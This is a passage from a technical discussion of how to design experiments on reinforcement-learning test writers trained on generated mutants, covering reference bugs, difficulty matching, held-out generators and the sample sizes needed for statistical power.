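The repair experiment by Choi and colleagues allows a rough version of this calculation. On human bugs, human reference bugs gave 67.5% and model reference bugs gave 65.4%. On the two sets of model bugs, human reference bugs averaged 11.4% and model reference bugs averaged 15.4%. Using reference bugs from the same kind of source as the bugs being repaired therefore helped by about three points on average, or four of the 127 tasks. Combining all four sources gave the best results on both sets of model bugs, which is a reason to include them all.

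Mutant difficulty cancels out of the final comparison, but it still affects training. All these systems use a form of reinforcement learning in which a test writer learns nothing from a mutant that every attempt kills or every attempt misses. If A's mutants were too easy, the writer trained on them might do worse for that reason alone. Researchers could match the difficulty of the two sources by running several untrained test writers on every mutant, then choosing mutants from A and B with similar kill rates. They would first need to remove equivalent mutants, which would otherwise look very difficult.

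The held-out generator should differ in method and prompt as well as model, because changing only the model that wrote SWE-Mutation's mutants hardly changed the ranking of test writers. The real bugs should date from after the test writer's original training.

Such an experiment needs many more bugs than HarnessLLM's evaluation had. The margin of error on a rate near 50% is about ten percentage points with 100 bugs and about three with 1,000. Each version also needs several training runs, because ATGen's two published results for its adaptive version differ by 0.8 points.
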